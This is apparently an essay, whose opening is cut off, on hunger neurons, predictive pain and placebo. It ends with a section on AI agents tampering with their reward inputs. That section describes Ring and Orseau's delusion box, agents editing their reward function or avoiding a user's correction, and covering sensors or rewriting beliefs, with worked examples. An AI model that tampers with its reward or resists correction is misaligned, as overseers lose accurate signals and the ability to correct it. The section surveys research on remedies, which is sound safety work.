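*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), by J. Nicholas Betley and colleagues, reported the same kind of anticipatory fall, including in response to cues that mice had learned to associate with food. For *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* (2015), the third team recorded the cells' electrical spikes instead of a glow, so the result doesn't depend on one technique. However, the glow is an average over many cells,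 so a minority could behave differently.

### Calories have to follow

If the fall in AgRP activity is a prediction about food, it should reverse when the prediction is wrong. In 2017 Zhenwei Su, Amber Alhadeff and Betley tested this with a strawberry-flavoured gel made with or without calories. Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System* reports that the sight and smell of the calorie-free gel did not change this activity in mice that had never encountered it. Eating the gel lowered the activity for only about 200 seconds, and the fall shrank over repeated trials.

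The same mice then got the gel with calories. This time activity fell after they ate and stayed low. At their second meal of this gel, activity fell before they started eating, so one meal with calories had been enough to create an expectation. Other mice got the gel with calories first. When they later got the calorie-free gel, activity also fell before they ate, but it came back after about 200 seconds.

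When a mouse eats, it gets both sensory cues and calories from the food. To separate the two, Beutler, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger*, delivered nutrients through a tube into the stomachs of mice, so the mice received them without seeing, smelling or tasting food.

| What the mice received | Sight, smell or taste | Calories | Change in AgRP activity |
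|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate in a cage | Yes | No | −20% at 5 minutes, −7% at 20 minutes |
| Chocolate to eat | Yes | Yes | −29% at 5 minutes, −25% at 20 minutes |
| Liquid food into the stomach | No | Yes | −15% at 5 minutes, −20% at the end |
| Glucose into the stomach | No | Yes | −27% at the end |
| Sucralose (a calorie-free sweetener) into the stomach | No | No | −2% at the end |
| Water into the stomach | No | No | −2% at the end |

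Food cues alone produce a quick fall in the hunger neurons' activity that soon fades, while calories alone produce a fall that builds up over minutes and lasts. Sugar, fat and protein all had this lasting effect, and more calories meant a larger fall. The response to water shows that a full stomach isn't enough to produce it. Both laboratories found that injecting either of two gut hormones, cholecystokinin and peptide YY, lowers the activity, but they disagree about a third hormone, amylin. In experiments by Beutler and colleagues, leptin took hours to act.

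The quick fall also seems to predict how much the mouse is about to eat, not just that food is present. Mice whose neural activity fell further when they saw chow ate more of it over the next 20 minutes, although the size of the fall explained only about a third of the variation in how much they ate. A bacterial toxin that made hungry mice feel ill cut the fall from 35 to 13 per cent and the amount they ate from 0.57 to 0.10 grams.

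### Learned and unlearned cues

The gel experiments show that mice can learn the anticipatory response, but some of it may be innate. Mice responded to chow the first time Knight's team tested them, but laboratory mice normally eat chow, so they could already have learned to respond to it. Chocolate was new to them, and activity still fell the first time they saw it. They may have been born with a response to something in its smell, or it may have resembled foods they knew. The response became faster with experience, with the time constant shortening from 40 seconds on the first trial to 17 on the fourth.

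*AgRP neuron activity predicts and tracks the glycemic response to oral glucose* (2026) found a similar kind of learning. The neurons' activity began to fall about four minutes before mice received a dose of glucose. It fell earlier in mice getting their second dose than in mice getting their first, presumably because the mice that had already had a dose had learned that the preparations were followed by glucose.

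Taste has a separate effect. Aitken, Ly and colleagues (2023), in *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food*, found that AgRP activity dipped each time a mouse licked something sweet or fatty, and recovered within seconds of the last lick. Sucralose and silicone oil, which feels like fat in the mouth, both produced these dips despite having no calories. The dips continued throughout a session, so they weren't limited to the period before the mice could find out whether the liquid was food. Calories still affected the overall level of activity, which fell by 5.2 standard deviations over ten minutes of drinking sucrose and by 2.3 with sucralose.

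The response to a particular food's look and smell therefore seems easy to create and weaken, while the response to sweetness and fat is more persistent. This more persistent response is a good candidate for an innate one, but it could be partly learned, since mice drink sweet, fatty milk from birth.

Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, identified one route by which information about expected food reaches the AgRP neurons. A group of cells in the paraventricular nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, excites the AgRP neurons. When a fasted mouse was given a food pellet, these cells became less active within seconds, before the mouse touched it. Their activity then gradually recovered, while that of the AgRP neurons stayed low. This suggests that the paraventricular cells contribute to the initial fall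 in AgRP activity and that signals from the gut sustain it.

The same cells help to predict a food shortage. When the researchers took away the mice's food at lights-out, AgRP activity rose within an hour, although levels of ghrelin, insulin and leptin had not changed significantly. Walker and colleagues think the mice's failure to find food probably triggered the rise. Silencing the paraventricular cells for a long period made mice eat persistently less, so input from these cells matters for ordinary appetite.

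Another route runs through the dorsomedial hypothalamus, whose cells inhibit the AgRP neurons and respond to sweet and fatty tastes. Both relays are in the hypothalamus, but according to Byrnes's division, the memory that a strawberry flavour means calories should be in a learning region such as the cortex. Recordings from the relays can't show where that memory is stored or how it influences them.

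### Reward as the reduction of a need

None of these recordings shows how a change in hunger becomes a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a rule for this. They describe the body's state as a list of levels, such as glucose, water and temperature. Each has a set point, the level at which the body works best. The drive is a measure of how far the whole state is from its set points:

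D(H) = (Σ |s<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>|<sup>n</sup>)<sup>1/m</sup>

Here H is the body's current state, h<sub>i</sub> is the level of one variable, s<sub>i</sub> is its set point, and n and m control how steeply the drive rises as the gaps widen. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose energy is the only need, its set point is 10 and an animal is at 4. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the gap, or 36. A snack that adds 2 units raises the animal to 6 and lowers the drive to 16, so the reward, which is the drop in drive, is 20. At a level of 8, the same snack would give a reward of 4. At the set point it would overshoot, and the reward would be −4. The same rule therefore makes food worth more to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one.

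Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal maximising this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided that it discounts the future by giving later rewards less weight. Without discounting, gains and losses along the way cancel out, and the total reward depends only on the first and last levels. An animal that nearly starved and then recovered would get the same total as one that ate regularly. Discounting prevents this because closing a gap earlier earns more reward.

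### Taste as an estimate

Digestion takes far longer than a bite, yet dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain calculates the reward from an estimate of what the food will do, based mainly on its taste and smell:

r = D(H) − D(H + K<sub>est</sub>)

The body's actual state still changes only by K, the nutrition that arrives. The estimate can come from evolution or from earlier meals.

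An older experiment with thirsty animals supports the distinction between how rewarding water is, which depends on taste, and when an animal has had enough, which depends on the amount delivered. The animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. On this model, the stomach water had an estimated benefit of zero because the animals never tasted it. When water came by both routes, however, they stopped seeking more once the total was enough, regardless of how much came by each route.

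Saccharin has the opposite problem, because it tastes sweet but has no calories. Suppose the animal at level 4 estimates from the taste that saccharin is worth 2 units. The rule gives a reward of 20, but the animal stays at 4 and the drive stays at 36. If, for illustration, each taste without calories halves the estimate, the next two rewards are 11 and 5.75, and later ones keep shrinking towards zero. Keramati and Gutkin say that experience can correct a learned estimate in this way. The response to the calorie-free gel fits this account, since it faded over repeated trials. The dips caused by sucralose are harder to fit, since they persisted, at least within a session. A taste estimate supplied by evolution might be slow to correct or impossible to correct fully.

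Their proof holds only while the estimates are right on average. For very tasty food, they also consider adding a bonus to the reward that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 5, the snack at the set point would have a reward of 1 instead of −4, so the animal would eat it and end up at 12. A second snack would have a reward of −7, so the animal would stop eating and settle above its set point. Better estimates would not prevent this overeating, because the animal hasn't misjudged the calories.

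### What does the prediction change?

In the model by Keramati and Gutkin, the drive falls only when nutrients arrive. AgRP activity falls earlier and looks more like the drive the animal would have after the meal, D(H + K<sub>est</sub>). In the energy example, activity would drop from 36 to 16 when the animal noticed the snack, stay there if 2 units arrived, and return to 36 if nothing did, much as it recovered when the chocolate stayed in its cage. The size of the drop would then be the estimated relief, which should increase with both the animal's need and the food's calories. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation of AgRP neural activity* (2023) describes both patterns.

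The formula does not exactly match the data. It predicts less relief close to the set point, but liquid food in the stomach lowered AgRP neuron activity by about as much in fed mice (21 per cent) as in fasted ones (20 per cent). Byrnes accepts that AgRP neurons are part of a feedback system but doubts that they literally compare a level with a set point. In reply to a similar objection, Keramati and Gutkin argue that the same mathematics can describe a body that merely settles where opposing influences balance.

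Researchers also disagree about whether the fall in activity is itself rewarding. Betley and colleagues found that mice avoid whatever activates the neurons, which suggests that hunger is unpleasant and that the fall brings relief. If so, the sight of food is rewarding before any calories arrive. Hungry mice should then readily learn tasks that switch the neurons off, but Siemian (2021) points out that they failed to learn simple ones. Knight's laboratory argued in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) that the neurons' activity makes food more rewarding instead of making its absence unpleasant.

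A hungry mouse that notices food still eats it, even though the activity of its AgRP neurons has dropped. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019) offers an explanation. AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y (NPY), whose effect outlasts their firing. When researchers stimulated the neurons for five minutes and then stopped, mice given food up to an hour later still ate more, but mice lacking NPY did not. This lasting hunger took about four minutes to build up and about 47 minutes to decay. In an announcement from UCSF (2015), Knight suggested that drugs aimed at these neurons might affect "the decision to go to the grocery store" more than the next bite.

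The activity still has some influence during a meal. When Aitken and colleagues used light to cancel the brief dips in activity during licking, mice drank in about 27 bouts instead of 17. The same number of light pulses at random times had no effect. Taste therefore helps end a meal as well as making it enjoyable.

The prediction thus changes the brain's estimate of relief and, for a few minutes, its need signal. It reduces the search for food more than the desire to eat. It does not correct the body's energy shortage, so the signal recovers if no calories arrive.

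## What limits the brain's influence over its own signals?

A hungry person can picture a plate of pasta in detail and stay just as hungry. Yet expectations alter the same kinds of signal quite easily. The sight of food quiets a mouse's hunger neurons before it eats, and an inert cream makes heat hurt less when people believe it is a painkiller. If the learning parts of the brain can change these signals, why can't people simply think their hunger or pain away?

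One limit on the brain's influence over its own signals is that the body keeps supplying evidence. When mice ate a gel that turned out to have no calories, the activity of their hunger neurons recovered within minutes. Another limit is that people have much less choice over what they expect than over what they imagine.

### A circuit that defers until it has evidence

Byrnes proposes a circuit that would explain both the influence and its limits. He calls it a toy model and has worked it through in his head but not simulated it. His example is the production of digestive enzymes, which break down food. An animal that starts making them before a meal digests faster, so predicting when food is coming helps.

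The circuit consists of a learned predictor (one of the Thought Assessors) and an innate part that sets how much enzyme the body makes. The predictor receives information about what the animal is sensing, doing and planning, and puts out a suggested level. The innate part then does one of three things:

1. Usually it has no evidence about whether a meal is coming, so it adopts the suggestion. If the predictor suggests 30 units, the body makes 30.
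2. If the animal is already eating and has too little enzyme, the innate part ignores the suggestion and sets a higher level, say 80.
3. If production has gone on for a long time and no food has arrived, it ignores the suggestion and sets the level to zero.

The level the innate part sets also goes back to the predictor as a ground-truth correction, showing the output it should have produced a fraction of a second earlier. If the predictor's output was 30 and the innate part set the level at 80, the error is 50. The predictor's connections then change so that its output in a similar situation will be closer to 80.

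When the innate part adopts the predictor's suggestion, however, the suggestion is compared with itself. The error is 30 minus 30, or zero, and it would also be zero if the predictor had suggested 5 or 500. A circuit whose innate part always deferred would therefore never detect the predictor's mistakes.

The predictor can still learn between corrections if the situation changes. Suppose the animal smells food and the suggestion rises from 30 to 60. The 60 then serves as the correct value for the earlier moment, so the predictor learns to raise its suggestion in response to whatever came before the smell. But this only makes successive predictions agree. Evidence from the mouth and stomach enters through the corrections, and over time the predictor settles where the upward and downward corrections cancel out.

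Byrnes applies the same idea to a story by the psychotherapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared, and he came to love climbing ladders. On Byrnes's reading, the prediction of fear sustained itself while nothing changed, until an innate circuit shut down a taxing reaction that had gone on too long, and this correction retrained the predictor. This is only an anecdote, and ordinary extinction could also explain it.

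### A toy calculation

Byrnes suspects that real brains average the prediction and the evidence instead of switching between them. The predictive-processing formula for pain does the same, and adding a second line to it shows the effect on learning:

felt pain = w × expected pain + (1 − w) × incoming signal

new expectation = old expectation + 0.3 × (felt pain − old expectation)

The weight on expectation, w, runs from 0 to 1. In the second line, the expectation moves 30 per cent of the way towards the felt pain on each trial. Suppose someone expects pain of 20 out of 100 and the incoming signal is a steady 60. If w is 0.5, the felt pain is 40. That is 20 more than expected, so the expectation rises by 6, to 26, and its gap from the signal shrinks from 40 to 34.

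| Weight on expectation (w) | Felt pain on the first trial | Gap after one trial | Gap after ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 28 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 34 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

An expectation that changes pain is also corrected more slowly, because it makes the error look smaller. As long as w is below 1, the expectation is still corrected eventually. If w is 1, the person always feels exactly what they expected and learns nothing, as in the enzyme circuit without corrections.

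The weight seems to be fairly low in real people. In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) estimated an average weight of 0.21 from people's ratings of painful heat. With that value, the toy calculation leaves a gap of only 2.7 after ten trials. Some false expectations about pain last for days, though averaging alone should make them fade quickly.

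### Expectations that confirm themselves

Marieke Jepma, then a researcher in Tor Wager's laboratory, noticed that some volunteers kept expecting pain even after repeatedly learning that a stimulus was mild. In 2018 she and her colleagues published two experiments on this, with 26 and 34 people respectively.

*Hacking the Predictive Mind* (2024) describes how the volunteers first learned to associate abstract shapes with drawings of thermometers showing a high or low temperature. In the test, they saw a shape, rated how much pain they expected, felt heat on the forearm or lower leg, and rated the pain. The shape gave no information about the heat. Wager says in the Association of American Universities' *The More Pain You Expect, The More You Feel, New Study Shows* that the hottest setting felt about like holding a hot cup of coffee.

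People reported more pain after the "high" shapes, and more pain on one trial led them to expect more the next time. After a "high" shape, pain that was worse than expected raised their expectation, but milder pain did little to lower it. After a "low" shape, milder pain changed their expectation more than worse pain did.

This bias can make a false expectation last indefinitely. Suppose the incoming signal is 50 or 70 at random, whichever shape appears, and people move their expectation 30 per cent of the way towards a confirming experience but only 10 per cent towards a contradicting one. The expectation for the "low" shape will hover around 55, because at that point a 50 lowers it by 1.5 and a 70 raises it by 1.5. The expectation for the "high" shape will likewise settle around 65. If w, the weight on expectation, is 0, the average pain is the same after both shapes, even though the expectations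 differ. If w is 0.5, the average pain is 57.5 after the "low" shape and 62.5 after the "high" one. A lasting difference in pain therefore requires both the bias and some weight on expectation. Jepma's team reached the same conclusion by fitting models to their data.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues, who include Wager, found the same bias without training. They showed 111 people dots that supposedly represented ten earlier participants' ratings but were placed at random. People rated the same heat as more painful after seeing dots that indicated high ratings. The effect shrank only modestly over three days of testing. *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception* (2025) also reports that the effects of uninformative cues weakened but persisted.

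These results bear on whether altered pain changes what people learn, which the placebo-cream experiments left open. In Yazdanpanah and colleagues' analysis, the pain people reported helped predict the pain they expected next, so reported pain does seem to act as a teaching signal. However, the same people gave both ratings, so some of the link may come from their habits in using the scale. Jepma's cues also altered the Neurologic Pain Signature, which the cream barely changed. But her scanner experiment had less than a tenth as many people as the cream experiments, and a cue that changes from trial to trial may act differently from a cream.

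Other evidence suggests that people can correct a false belief even when an experimenter says it is true. Hird, Charalambous and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception*, gave 61 people electric pulses on the hand, each preceded by a number from 2 to 8 that supposedly indicated its strength. The experimenters said the numbers were always accurate, but half of the 2s and 8s were false. In the models that fitted best, people gradually revised what they took each number to mean. One volunteer hardly revised at all, while another did so quickly.

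Those models corrected expectations using the pulse itself rather than how it felt, so expectation could not mask the error. Hird's team did not compare them with a model in which learning comes from felt pain, so the result doesn't rule out Jepma's feedback loop. An earlier analysis of the same data suggested that a belief has less influence when it is very far from the stimulus. If so, w in the toy calculation would fall as the gap grew, and large errors would be easier to correct than small ones.

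Outside the laboratory, people can also explain away evidence that contradicts their expectations. In *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (University of Amsterdam, 2018), Jepma gives the example of a surgical patient who expects walking to hurt. When it doesn't, the patient may attribute this to coincidence instead of recovery. She suggests this could contribute to chronic pain, but her experiments did not test patients.

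### Imagining a meal is not expecting one

People can wiggle a thumb at will, but they can't salivate or widen their pupils in the same way. Byrnes attributes this to different signals training the two kinds of response. People learn to move a thumb because doing so gets them things they want. The predictor for tears learns only from whether tears followed, not from whether crying was useful.

The brain can still influence these signals indirectly. Someone who wants to cry can think about kittens shivering in cold rain, but this depends on the predictor having already learned to associate such thoughts with crying, which the person doesn't choose. Imagining pasta should be less effective at reducing hunger, because on this model the predictor can learn that imagined meals bring no calories.

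Sensory evidence also limits which thoughts are available. Byrnes can imagine a cat on his desk, but he can't make himself believe he is looking at one. Similarly, a hungry person can't decide to believe they are eating.

The brain has to tell imagination from perception, even though both use much of the same machinery. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains why they would share it. People need what they have learned from real tea and jelly to guess whether they would like tea-flavoured jelly, and a second copy of that knowledge would be wasteful. But imagining the jelly shouldn't lead them to conclude that they have had enough sweets for the day.

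The brain might use two clues to tell imagined things from real ones. Imagined things usually have less sensory detail, and people usually call them up on purpose. Neither clue is reliable by itself, since some images come to mind involuntarily and people also direct their attention on purpose when they look at real things. The brain may have to weigh several clues together.

Experiments show that the brain sometimes mistakes imagination for perception. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, argue that people judge something to be real when its signal is strong enough, so a vivid mental image is easier to mistake for perception. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, describe ordinary people making this mistake while trying to detect an image. This work is about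 vision, so applying it to hunger and pain is an inference. It would fit the everyday observation that faintly imagining a meal doesn't relieve hunger.

Thoughts can still produce real rewards. Byrnes points out that someone alone in bed can remember a joke, laugh and enjoy it, with no bodily shortage to contradict the thought.

People can also calm themselves by reinterpreting events, for example by deciding that an insult was unintentional. But according to the philosopher Carruthers in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, most people need coaching to do this well, and the effect is usually brief. Beliefs people acquire without trying, such as the belief that a cream is a painkiller, can change their experience immediately. What people can achieve through deliberate effort is therefore a poor guide to how much influence the learning parts of the brain have.

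### Is the influence useful or a side effect?

If pain exists to protect the body, letting beliefs change it seems risky. Someone whose twisted ankle hurts less because of a sham treatment might walk on it too soon.

Some explanations treat placebo effects as a way of managing the burden of the body's defences. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that pain, fever and other symptoms are often defences rather than direct results of damage. These defences use energy and keep people from doing other things, so it makes sense to adjust them to circumstances. A trusted treatment signals that help has arrived and that the body can change how it uses its resources.

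Pete Trimmer and colleagues developed a model of this idea for the immune system in 2013. A starving or threatened animal may do better to postpone an immune response that uses a lot of energy. When signs appear that food or safety is coming, it can fight the infection fully with less risk.

Carruthers objects that sympathy from other people doesn't reliably mean that food is plentiful or danger has passed. He adds that the model doesn't explain why the immune system should be adjusted through felt pain instead of directly. He also cites evidence that placebos change immune and hormonal responses only after conditioning with a real drug, whereas belief in a treatment can relieve pain on its own.

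He raises a similar objection to Steinkopf's 2015 proposal that symptoms are partly signals for help and can fade once help comes. The proposal could explain why a patient stops groaning, but not why the pain itself feels less bad.

Carruthers thinks the effect on pain is a by-product of a general mechanism that lets beliefs about value change experience. Early humans lived in tribes whose members shared tastes, fears and rules, and children had to learn these quickly. It would have helped if being told that a food was good made it taste better. The same mechanism would then affect pain too, even if that brought no benefit of its own. He points to other effects that look equally useless, such as people's tendency to like something more after being tricked into thinking they chose it.

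He admits that his argument is speculative and that proving something has no adaptive purpose is hard. The argument also covers only relief that comes from belief. He treats conditioned relief as a separate process that humans share with other animals, so the placebo effects in rats and mice need another explanation.

In *Pain*, Seymour argues that pain's main function is to teach. A child who touches a hot stove benefits less from pulling the hand away than from avoiding hot stoves afterward. A good teaching signal should depend on more than the strength of the stimulus, and the brain may need to weaken it when escape or food is more urgent. On this view, changes in pain would be adjustments to the teaching signal, and a placebo would exploit a system that normally works with better information. Seymour leaves open whether the teaching signal is the same as the pain people consciously feel.

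## When does an agent gain by altering its reward inputs?

People in pain can't choose to believe that a cream is a painkiller, but a program that plans ahead can choose to change its own inputs if it has an action that does so. It can predict how each action, including covering a sensor or editing a stored estimate, would affect its reward, and pick whichever scores best. Whether it gains by tampering depends on what its designers reward and on how it judges its plans.

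### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave this problem a simple mathematical form. They put an imaginary device, the delusion box, between an agent and its environment. A small program in the box transforms each observation from the environment before the agent receives it. At first the program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent writes the program as part of each action, so it can give itself any observation it chooses.

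The agents in their analysis are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected score. No real computer could run one, but they indicate what a very capable learner would aim for. Ring and Orseau compared four:

- A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation.
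- A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations pass a test for having reached the goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can.

All except the knowledge-seeking agent use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1 and leaves it there. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability p, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would always give full reward. The box is therefore the better choice once

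p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from the intended task will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it will use the box by the time it is 91 per cent sure. Success at the task can delay the switch, but prevents it only if the task already gives the maximum reward.

The goal-seeking agent shows itself the shortest series of observations that passes its test, and the prediction-seeking agent shows itself something easy to predict. Both therefore stop observing the real world. The reinforcement-learning agent has to replace only its reward and can leave its other observations unchanged, so, as Ring and Orseau point out, it can still reason and take in information, unlike a human drug user. They also considered agents whose code the environment can change. The reinforcement-learning agent then keeps its maximum reward only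 while the code that secures it survives, and under some simplifying conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

The knowledge-seeking agent mostly does not use the box because it can learn little about the outside world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They argue for most of these results but do not fully prove them.

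### Scoring the model instead of the observation

Most designers want an agent to do something other than learn. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a way to keep agents from altering their inputs that would work for other goals too, and he began with the example of his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs themselves and judged how they were doing from his mental model of the world, so fooling his own eyes would not have made them any better off. He could watch a film that evening without mistaking its scenes for information about the dogs.

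His agent does the same in two steps. It learns a model of the environment from its actions and observations, and then computes its score, or utility, from the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u<sub>q</sub>(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is one possible history of the hidden states in that model. The formula averages value over the possible hidden histories, weighting each by its probability under the model. If happy dogs are worth 1, unhappy dogs are worth 0, and the model gives a 0.7 probability that the dogs are happy, the score is 0.7.

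Hibbard worked through two small examples in which an agent does worse if it overwrites what it sees. In one, three on/off variables step through a repeating cycle of seven patterns, with a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores when its on/off action matches the third. If it overwrites what it sees, it misses the slips and loses track of the third variable. In the other example, a variable takes a random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same, and the agent scores by guessing its next value. An agent that keeps watching is always right on the three steps when the value stays the same and right half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that overwrites its view.

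As Hibbard acknowledges, two examples are not a general proof. Both also reward the agent for matching a hidden fact, so accurate information is directly useful. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had already learned the rules would place no extra value on continuing to observe. Neither example lets the agent alter its model directly.

His method also requires the designer to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. A designer might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the program would have to find something in the learned model that matches both John Smith and his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Linking shame to a learned concept, such as an admired scientist, is similarly difficult for the genome.

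In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) used a related idea in a toy design. Balogh trained networks to bring water to thirsty simulated people and defined harm by what happens to the person rather than by a reported token. Someone or something still has to make the person's condition observable, and trials with false witnesses helped identify the conditions on which the design depends.

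### Reading a causal influence diagram

In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which incentives each remedy removes and under what assumptions. These diagrams show what can affect what in an agent's situation. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are rewards and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

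An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause it and the event would in turn increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a path along the arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward. Three such paths matter here:

| Path | Example with the heating robot |
|---|---|
| Action → state of the world → reward | Turning on the heating |
| Action → later reward function → reward | Editing the code that turns temperature into reward |
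| Action → link between world and observation → observation → reward | Covering the thermometer |

The middle path is reward-function tampering, and the bottom one is reward-input tampering. The agent can have an instrumental goal of a given kind only if the matching path is present. The path doesn't guarantee the goal, because an arrow shows only a possible influence. For example, an agent gains nothing by editing its reward function if that function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

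Sometimes an event affects an agent's reward only through the agent's own later decisions. The agent's only reason to influence such an event is to get better information. For example, a robot might wipe its camera lens to get a clearer picture, if the picture affects its reward only by helping it choose what to do next.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid to show how an agent might edit its own reward function. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user on one square will correct the mistake if the agent comes by. Other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and then collects everything.

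Current-reward-function optimisation changes how the agent scores imagined futures. At step k, a standard agent adds up

R(S<sub>k+1</sub>; Θ<sub>k+1</sub>) + R(S<sub>k+2</sub>; Θ<sub>k+2</sub>) + …

where S is the state of the world and Θ is the version of the reward function in force at that step. The modified agent adds up

R(S<sub>k+1</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>) + R(S<sub>k+2</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>) + …

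so it judges every future state by the function it has now. Switching the rock reward to +1 tomorrow no longer adds anything to today's score. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Hibbard proved a similar result, that an agent would not change its own utility function if it made only changes that its current function rated as a strict improvement. His proof also requires that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program.

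This removes the direct path from a later reward function to reward, but an indirect path can remain. If the reward function changed tomorrow, the agent would then act differently, and today's function might assign those actions low reward. An agent that takes this into account will try to keep its current function. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

Everitt and colleagues describe another version of the agent that plans on the false assumption that its current reward function will control all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so it accepts the correction and ends up gathering diamonds. The drawback is that it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, may naturally behave like this.

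These conclusions rest on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- It is uninformative about how the world will develop. Otherwise an agent might change it just to see how the user reacts and learn something useful.
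- It is state-based, so it scores what happens in the world and not which reward function is in force at the time.

If an agent foresees changes to its reward function, the function must be private, state-based and uninformative for us to conclude that the agent's only goal for it is to preserve it. If an agent ignores future changes, the function must still be private and state-based, but it may be informative.

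A different remedy lets the agent plan for corrections without resisting them. The agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent cannot change this fact, so its only instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues warn that this could still lead an agent to interrogate its user by force. The designers must also specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should accept.

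### Basing reward on a belief

An intact reward function can still receive false inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only nearby squares and can add fake diamonds to its view, as if it had taped small pictures to its camera lens. Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the current reward function would give reward for the fake diamonds just as a future one would. The agent may avoid adding them if it needs a clear view to plan, but it no longer has that reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

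In principle, a reward function based on the agent's entire history of actions and observations could detect the taping. Designers could even reward only the exact sequence of actions that completes the task, but if they knew that sequence, they could program it directly.

Everitt and colleagues therefore turn to a form of Hibbard's proposal called belief-based reward. The reward function takes as input the agent's belief state, which summarizes past actions and observations and is used to predict what comes next. Observations affect reward only through this belief state. If the belief state records that the agent taped a picture to its lens, the agent does not treat the picture as evidence of a diamond.

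The agent's belief can now be tampered with too. The paper addresses this through the predictive model, the part of the agent that turns experience into beliefs. Suppose one model represents 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would respond to them in opposite ways, so changing the model could change the reward even if nothing in the world changed.

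As with reward functions, whether an agent has an instrumental goal to influence its model depends on how it plans. An agent that foresees the effects of a changed model may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present one. There is no instrumental goal to influence the model if the agent plans as if its present model will produce all its later beliefs and guide all its later actions. This second result holds only if the reward function is fixed, the model is private, and the agent does not expect to learn about the world by observing its later models.

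The paper does not separately discuss overwriting a single stored estimate. Its reasoning still applies if reward in an imagined future depends on the belief that the agent's present model would reach given everything the agent had done, including the overwriting. It does not apply if reward depends on whatever the memory contains later.

Even an untampered belief doesn't guarantee the right reward. Everitt and colleagues note that the reward function has to interpret belief states correctly, or the agent can seek out states the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is going well, because a belief can't contain information the agent never received.

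### The warm room

A small calculation shows how these designs differ. An agent's job is to make a room warm, and a warm room is worth 1. If the agent does nothing, the room will be warm with probability 0.1. Heating has a penalty of 0.3 and makes the room warm with probability 0.9. Covering the sensor so that it always reads "warm" has a penalty of 0.05, and rewriting the agent's own estimate to "warm" has a penalty of 0.1. Neither affects the temperature.

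| Action | Reward on the sensor reading | Reward on the later belief | Outcomes judged by the present model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heat the room | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cover the sensor | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rewrite the estimate | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Each score is the expected reward minus the cost. Heating scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 in every column because it warms the room, which changes both the reading and the belief.

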